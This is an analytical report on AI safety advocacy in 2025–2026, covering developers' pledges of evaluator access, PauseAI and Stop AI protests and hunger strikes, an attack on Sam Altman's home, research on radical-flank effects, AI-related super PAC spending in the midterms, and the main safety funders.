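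Small groups have to pay lawyers to answer subpoenas, and people may be slower to confide in a group whose messages could end up with OpenAI. But the subpoenas also brought Encode more attention than ever before. Revanur then had to decide how hard to fight a company she would be negotiating with for years. The two sides have since worked together, and in 2026 both supported an Illinois safety law and the July petition on pacing AI development.

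### Promises of access for independent evaluators

In September 2026 the leading developers offered outsiders more access to their work than any watchdog had obtained before. Dario Amodei promised evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would follow. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that on 15 September OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require such arrangements. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release.

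OpenAI and Google DeepMind already paid outside testers, and a federal office tests some models by agreement. But OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using a model widely for some time. The Hugging Face breach began with models that OpenAI was running internally, so evaluators working inside a company could see a kind of risk that tests shortly before release would miss.

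The hacking incidents best explain why the companies made these promises. Amodei named the Hugging Face breach as one of his reasons. In August, two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI was already asking California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The breaches made it harder for developers to argue that their own engineers were enough without outside oversight.

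Coxon's resignation on 8 September better explains the timing, since Amodei's essay and OpenAI's support for the bill came within days. It also made silence riskier for companies that compete for staff who share his fears. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives a less flattering explanation, that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just before selling shares to the public. Both motives may have influenced the companies, because a company that wants to look careful to investors wants its engineers to see it that way too.

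Advocacy groups seem to have influenced what the companies promised more than the decision itself. They had demanded independent audits for years, and non-profits such as METR had shown that outsiders could test frontier models competently. When the companies needed to offer something quickly, the idea was available and so were some of the people to carry it out. But not everything the companies promised came from campaigners. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry body to test models, based on the one that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body before Coxon resigned.

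### Can anyone enforce the promises?

An evaluator who finds a serious problem can't stop a release unless the company has agreed to let them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways to measure safety, a channel for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear rules on who is responsible. The September promises included little of this. Developers can also easily take back voluntary promises, as the four companies that weakened their pledges to pause showed.

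Existing law offers some help. If a developer writes evaluator access into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general can fine it for breaking that promise. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the limits of this protection, since the developer writes the framework and can change it. Investors in a publicly traded developer can also sue if it misled them about its safety practices, but they would have to show that the false statement cost them money.

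Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require outside audits of large developers. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits give outsiders less than the permanent access Amodei has promised, but companies can't cancel them.

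## Do protests against AI companies work?

Protests against AI companies have brought press coverage, new volunteers and some allies in the British Parliament, but none is known to have made a frontier developer stop training a model. The protests started very small and are growing. About 20 PauseAI members met in Parliament Square in February 2025 (Jones, *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*). In November 2026, around 1,000 people joined what PauseAI called its largest rally so far (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

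### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI organises lawful protests and relies mostly on volunteers. It wants a worldwide pause on training more powerful AI systems, with an international agency deciding when developers may safely resume. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the British chapter, national chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is fully independent. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026 it had no secure funding beyond June.

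People who join a PauseAI protest promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression and to treat police and bystanders with respect. PauseAI calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message" in its code of conduct.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience to draw attention to its cause. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after leaving PauseAI, which rejects lawbreaking. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. In April 2026, five people jointly led the group, which focused on developers' offices in San Francisco.

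In its best-known action, on 22 February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, and cited them when they refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of four offences. She received a 14-day sentence, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed*. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development.

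The police soon cut the chain, so the blockade disrupted OpenAI very little, but the prosecution kept the story in the press for more than a year. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. Kaufmyn was prepared to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

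### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI's best claim to have changed a developer's conduct comes from a campaign that asked for much less than a pause. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of the model's safety tests. The year before, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that include openness about such tests. PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August its British chapter published an open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

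Google said it was meeting its commitments. But *TIME*, which first reported the letter, also found that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine the model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

*One year of PauseAI UK* notes this sequence but does not quite claim credit for it. The letter may have helped, since it made a specific accusation that Google could answer by behaving differently next time. But the institute was also asking developers for access, and Google may have planned to grant it anyway. The campaign did give PauseAI lasting contacts in Parliament. That December, several of the politicians who had signed the letter spoke in a debate on AI safety that PauseAI had proposed, and PauseAI drafted some of the speeches. Much of this was lobbying rather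 than protest, and a mock trial alone would probably have achieved less.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, then began one outside Google DeepMind in London. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do so. Trazzi stopped after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes that Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded.

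One man held a hunger strike outside Anthropic, even though it has a better safety record than most of its rivals. A supporter commenting under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* argued that many of the company's employees already care about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. In London, a Dazed reporter saw several researchers from DeepMind and Meta stop to talk, while many more kept their eyes on the floor.

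A critic replying to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that hunger strikes attract only people who already agree, and that praising them encourages others to harm themselves. Another reader answered that people in the movement were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. Press coverage brought the protests a wider audience than the critic expected, but nobody measured what that audience thought of them.

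After his hunger strike, Trazzi became an organiser of Stop the AI Race, which has since made the same demand at three of the marches and rallies below. Hunger strikes have also continued. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reports that Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached his tenth day without food outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026. Pho also finds that few AI safety advocates are open to measures as drastic as their warnings might suggest.

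### The marches of 2026

| Date | Place | Turnout | Organisers | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | Just over 300 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Stop the AI Race | Developers should pause if all the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds | Stop the AI Race | The same |
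| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | Stop the AI Race | An end to the race between developers |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office | Irreplaceable | A freeze on development while Congress sets rules |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres |
| 5 December | Stockholm | Several hundred | PauseAI Sweden | A pause on the most advanced systems |

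The February count comes from PauseAI (2026), and journalists reported the others. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) covered the March event. Trazzi called it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history" in a post that Futurism quoted. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) recorded the July march, which passed the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

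Stop the AI Race wants the chief executive of every major lab to promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because of that wording and would have stayed away from a general march against AI. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) called the demand elegant. A company that makes the promise gives up nothing unless its rivals also stop, so it has little excuse for refusing. But a single major lab that kept going, anywhere in the world, would release all the others from the promise. No frontier developer is known to have made the promise because of a march. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, he gave reasons other than the marches.

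Major news hasn't always brought large crowds. Nine days after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic, only about two dozen people came to a rally outside a software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout on a Tuesday, while the larger marches were on Saturdays. Even so, attending a rally evidently takes much more commitment than reading an alarming post.

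PauseAI UK estimates, "very" roughly, that attendance at its protests doubles every seven months. It hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster. Starting from 1,000, that would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, though PauseAI UK expects an AI disaster to make attendance grow faster. The estimate is based on only a few events, and some of the growth came from allies, since Pull the Plug supplied about half the marchers in February.

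Pull the Plug campaigns on the existing harms of AI, so its alliance with PauseAI joined two camps that have often been hostile to each other. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The two groups did agree on slowing AI down. But as the coalition broadens, its marches focus less on catastrophic risk. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the December march in London, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction.

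Irreplaceable, which ran the October walkout, has founders from the climate movement, civil rights organisations and national unions. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes placards reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

In August, the month after the Hugging Face breach, protesters entered two OpenAI offices. Demonstrators dressed as rogue AI agents carried balloons into the lobby of the office in Bellevue, near Seattle (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). In Washington, D.C., 13 students occupied the company's office for two hours in a protest that ended in arrests (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

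### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, gained support in early 2026 when OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the US military's main AI supplier. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to seek more safeguards in the contract because an earlier effort had failed to reassure the public. That was a quicker response than any march obtained, though the boycott was only one part of a wide public reaction.

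The concession covered how the military uses OpenAI's models but didn't address whether the company should build stronger ones. Boycotting one company is also a poor way to slow the industry, since a customer who leaves ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude is still paying a frontier developer.

Boycotts may influence companies more through bad publicity than through lost sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted heavy media attention and when their reputation was already falling.

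### Threats and an attack

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

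On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had a manifesto that warned of human extinction, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Police arrested two more people that weekend after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

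PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had used their public forums. PauseAI found 34 messages from him over two years. One read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after being told it would.

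Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

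A couple of cases can't show whether protest groups make violence more or less likely. The groups also aren't the only source of fear about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so a frightened person could have found the same warning without visiting a protest forum.

### What research on other movements shows

A protest can bring a subject into the news and recruit people who later do other work for the cause. It can also change how the public sees other groups in the movement. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, which may make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unhinged.

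In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group that varied in how radical it was. When the other group used tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

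These were immediate reactions to written descriptions. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues looked for the effect in a real protest. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most tended to become more supportive of the charity.

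The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group of people unaware of the protests. The United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week and may have helped the charity. But the result is consistent with the experiments, which makes a large backlash against moderate groups less likely.

The radicals themselves seem to lose support. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020), on causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Blocking roads or vandalising property consistently lowered support for the movement that did it, even among people who sympathised with the cause.

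Violent protests are more likely to turn voters against a cause than nonviolent ones. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near black-led protests of the 1960s and early 1970s. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote nearby by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which affects whether people protest but not directly how they vote. The violent protests probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

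Ordinary rallies can matter too. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) used differences in weather to estimate the effects of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places with dry weather that day had bigger rallies. They later had a stronger local movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively.

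### How far the research applies to AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of an AI protest, although PauseAI announces its marches in advance, so a pollster could easily survey people before and after one.

The radical-flank effect depends on people being able to tell moderate groups from radical ones. Most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth long before protesters sat down on the M25 motorway. Few could name a moderate AI safety group, and PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore arrived in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and was asked about a man she had never worked with. Moderate AI groups may therefore benefit less from a radical flank than environmental charities do, and be blamed more for its actions.

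AI protesters have one advantage over Just Stop Oil, because chaining an office door annoys a company's staff rather than thousands of drivers. But it also gets less attention, and a protest can't make another group look moderate by comparison if hardly anyone hears about it.

The Tea Party result is encouraging for peaceful marches, but those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people on one day. They also put pressure on politicians who needed local votes, whereas a developer's managers don't face election. Most Americans already favour regulating AI, so marches may do more good by showing politicians that some voters care strongly about it than by persuading more people.

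Research on companies is less encouraging. *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), by King and Sarah Soule, examined how share prices reacted to protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protests hurt a company more when they received more coverage and when they concerned its workers or customers. They hurt less when the media had already covered the company heavily, because investors had other information about it. This may apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most heavily covered companies in the world.

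## What did election spending by AI safety groups achieve in 2026?

AI safety groups and their allies outspent the AI industry's main political network in the 2026 midterms, and most of the candidates they opposed in November lost. It is much less clear whether their money changed who won, because Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

### The committees

Four networks did most of the AI-related spending in federal races. The sums for the two largest come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which adds up Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings to 11 November. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives the figure for Guardrails Alliance, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives the figure for Tomorrow Together.

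| Network | What it wants | Main backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one federal law in place of state laws | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | $36.0 million spent |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | $26.8 million spent by its super PACs |
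| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter regulation, and an end to the AI industry's political influence | Tech workers and unions of teachers and professors | $11.7 million raised by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together | Much the same as Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors | $4 million of spending announced in October |

Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties, as Sledge (2026) recounts in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Much of the strategy's effect comes from the threat of attack, since a candidate who has seen a colleague attacked may decide to keep quiet. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

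Public First also has an arm for each party, because its founders think a lasting law needs support from both. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Gage reports that Anthropic gave it $40 million. Sledge notes that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, but opponents still treat Public First as Anthropic's project.

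Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together focus on defeating candidates. Guardrails mostly opposes those whom Leading the Future supports, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". In October a linked group, Guardrails Action, sent candidates a list of demands. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that the group threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to those who wouldn't commit to safety regulation. Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

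### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the same election differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. The most widely quoted totals come from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. On 6 November it showed $44.4 million in independent expenditures by committees that favour regulation and $27.9 million by their opponents. An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The tracker follows a chosen list of committees and takes its data from the FEC every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

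The $27.9 million is almost certainly too low. Three weeks earlier, Hashim and Irwin, writing for Transformer itself, had put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. PaidForPolitics splits the network's $36.0 million into $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against one, Alex Bores (figures are rounded). The tracker's figure matches the amount spent for candidates, so it probably left out the spending against Bores. If it also left out the other side's spending against candidates, the $44.4 million is too low as well. Either way, the committees that favour regulation spent more.

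Public First's super PACs account for $26.8 million of that side's spending. Most of the rest came from Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and a few smaller allies. These include You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Public First has reported a much larger sum for itself, over $63 million. The spending in its super PACs' filings totals only about $31 million, including $4.3 million given to other committees. The non-profit presumably spent the rest on lobbying, organising and advertisements that didn't ask people to vote for or against anyone, none of which count as independent expenditures. The gap is less surprising because Anthropic's gifts could pay for that kind of work but not for campaigning.

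Three other totals are in circulation:

- Curi's $48 million, from mid-October, covers safety groups and also individual donors, such as researchers who gave their own money.
- Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political money, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 seats. That is close to the $80.4 million one gets by adding $36.0 million to $44.4 million.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the figure at over $180 million, but this is what AI companies and a few rich individuals gave to political groups on both sides, not what the groups spent on candidates.

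The FEC figures exclude state races, where both sides also spent heavily, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change the totals a little.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in October 2025. The district covers much of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary would in effect choose its next member of Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement that blamed laws like his for a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

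By March the network had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported a March poll that put him on 20%, one point ahead of fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, with George Conway further back. Public First Action supplied the poll, and a one-point lead is too small to be meaningful in a survey of ordinary size, but Bores was clearly a serious contender.

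Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's super PACs spent $15.0 million supporting him, more than half of their spending on candidates in the whole election. He finished second to Lasher in June.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* includes no poll to confirm this. Bores did become far better known, partly because reporters covered the attacks. But the margin was also small enough that $8.2 million of hostile advertising could have decided the race.

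Lasher benefited from the AI industry's money even though he favoured regulating the industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and after the primary he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had paid to replace one supporter of regulation with another. It did not celebrate the result, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

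There is little sign that the attack worked as a warning to others. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his contest for a state Senate seat after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and criticising AI super PACs in his campaign. Sledge's reporting suggests that it was the AI industry that pulled back after New York. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to close general-election races.

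### Scott Wiener in California

Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for California's 11th District in San Francisco. Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, had held the seat since the 1980s. In October Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, on top of earlier gifts. PaidForPolitics's $26.8 million total would not include that money, because another committee spent it.

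He won in November. The national swing can't explain his win the way it can explain results in many other districts, because San Francisco is so heavily Democratic. But he had already represented the city in the state Senate for almost a decade, and nobody has published evidence that the outside money decided the race.

Bores and Wiener had each written a state law on frontier AI, and both ran in rich, Democratic cities with millions of dollars in support from Public First. Bores lost and Wiener won, so neither a record of regulating AI nor Public First's support seems to have been decisive. Wiener's victory may still be worth more to advocates than the other wins combined, because he has spent three years negotiating AI bills with developers and a reluctant governor, while most new members of Congress will need to learn the subject.

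### Greg Brockman's withdrawn gift

Brockman and his wife had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. News emerged in late September that he had withdrawn the offer, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin add that Transformer's reporting reportedly helped provoke the revolt, though they have an obvious interest in that claim.

Leading the Future's standing with other donors suffered around the time of the episode, perhaps because of it. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. A spokesman for Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, said Conway regretted giving money to the super PAC. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

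The $25 million that Leading the Future lost was nearly as much as Public First's super PACs spent on candidates. The loss made little difference to the campaign, because Leading the Future had too few races where its help would be welcome and ended the election with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's staff did more to cause the loss than any advocacy group did, although the groups had spent a year telling them what the super PAC was for.

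### The results in November

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election, Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all of them lost. This "11 for 11" record counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. The record covers ten people, nine of them Republicans.

CNBC reported in the summer that 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won their primaries. But a committee can raise its success rate by giving small sums to people who are bound to win, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticises this habit. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its candidates lost all three of the competitive races it picked. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where estimates of its support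 for Darline Graham range from $2.3 million to $4.8 million.

Republicans did badly across the country, though. They lost at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They also lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. Donald Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, about six times as much as all the AI super PACs together, but did not prevent these losses (Political Wire, *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash*, 2026).

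Public First supported both parties, so the effect of its backing can be compared with the effect of party. The table uses the general-election candidates Gage names.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Four won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Four lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. One won: Pete Ricketts |
| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | One won: Jared Moskowitz | Three lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

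A candidate's party predicts the result in every race except that of Ricketts, a Nebraska senator whose opponent was an independent. The AI network backing a candidate predicts very little about the result. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

Public First spent little on the general election. PaidForPolitics found $1.1 million from its super PACs in races that had been called by mid-November, compared with $6.8 million from Leading the Future. Most of Public First's money had gone into the primaries, so the November results are a poor measure of what that money achieved.

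A few races offer better evidence that the groups' spending helped. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in Colorado's 8th District, You Can Push Back spent $977,000 helping Rutinel win the Democratic primary, and Public First then spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. The primary spending is more informative because the national swing doesn't help one Democrat against another.

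A Democratic wave also doesn't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance opposed him, and the race was still too close to call the next morning, so a modest amount of spending could have affected the result. He was an awkward target, because BOLD PAC, the campaign committee of Hispanic Democrats in Congress, had defended him as someone who fought for AI safeguards.

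### What voters heard about AI

Most of the AI committees' advertising was about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption, and didn't mention AI, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. Voters who saw it would not have known that AI regulation was at stake. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

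Advertising like this can help elect a friendly candidate, who will know who paid for it, but it doesn't give the winner a mandate to regulate AI or to leave it unregulated.

Voters heard a great deal about data centres, usually from the candidates. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions of dollars calling his Republican opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million on Husted's side. Tomorrow Together announced a total budget of $4 million for six races, so it can claim only a small share of the credit for Brown's win.

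Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, for example, wrote a ban into its city charter. These votes are the clearest evidence of public anger at the AI industry, because people voted directly on data centres rather than on a candidate with positions on many issues. But voters who oppose data centres may not support auditing OpenAI's models.

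In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more voters said the same of other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voters could name as many factors as they liked, so the 56% includes people who would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI. Hashim, who favours regulation, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

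### What politicians concluded

Politicians may act on a belief about an election even if it is wrong. Two days later, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. Guardrails Alliance had hoped for this kind of reaction. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi before the vote that part of the test was whether people would clearly see AI money as a central factor in candidates' defeats.

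The safety groups' money may also have reassured candidates who would otherwise have kept quiet. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates in both parties because he feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would silence them. Candidates who know that such donors exist have less to fear from sponsoring a bill. A count of wins and losses would miss this effect, which is difficult to measure because nobody knows which bills legislators would have been too afraid to write without that support.

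Leading the Future changed its behaviour before election day. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and now helps lead the House caucus on AI safety. It also began saying that any AI law would need 60 Senate votes and therefore a broad coalition. It has promised to return for the 2028 elections, for which it already has $20 million.

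## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and does the money compromise it?

Most of the money for AI safety comes from a few technology fortunes, and several of the people behind them have also invested in AI companies. These donors strongly influence which groups survive. There is less evidence that they stop groups from opposing AI companies, even companies the donors have invested in.

### The main funders

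Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its public records show about $400 million in grants related to AI safety in 2025.

| Funder | Who is behind it | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
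| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Donors who choose projects on its website | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | The charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it | None | $250 million |

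The 2026 figures are rough projections based on the funders' plans or their giving earlier in the year. These organisations and a few smaller funds gave about $550 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient. The true total is a little lower because some of them fund each other. Most of the money pays for research and training rather than campaigns.

Tallinn is unusually open about wanting to restrict AI. His priorities include speed limits on development, liability laws, off-switches and committees that could veto dangerous projects.

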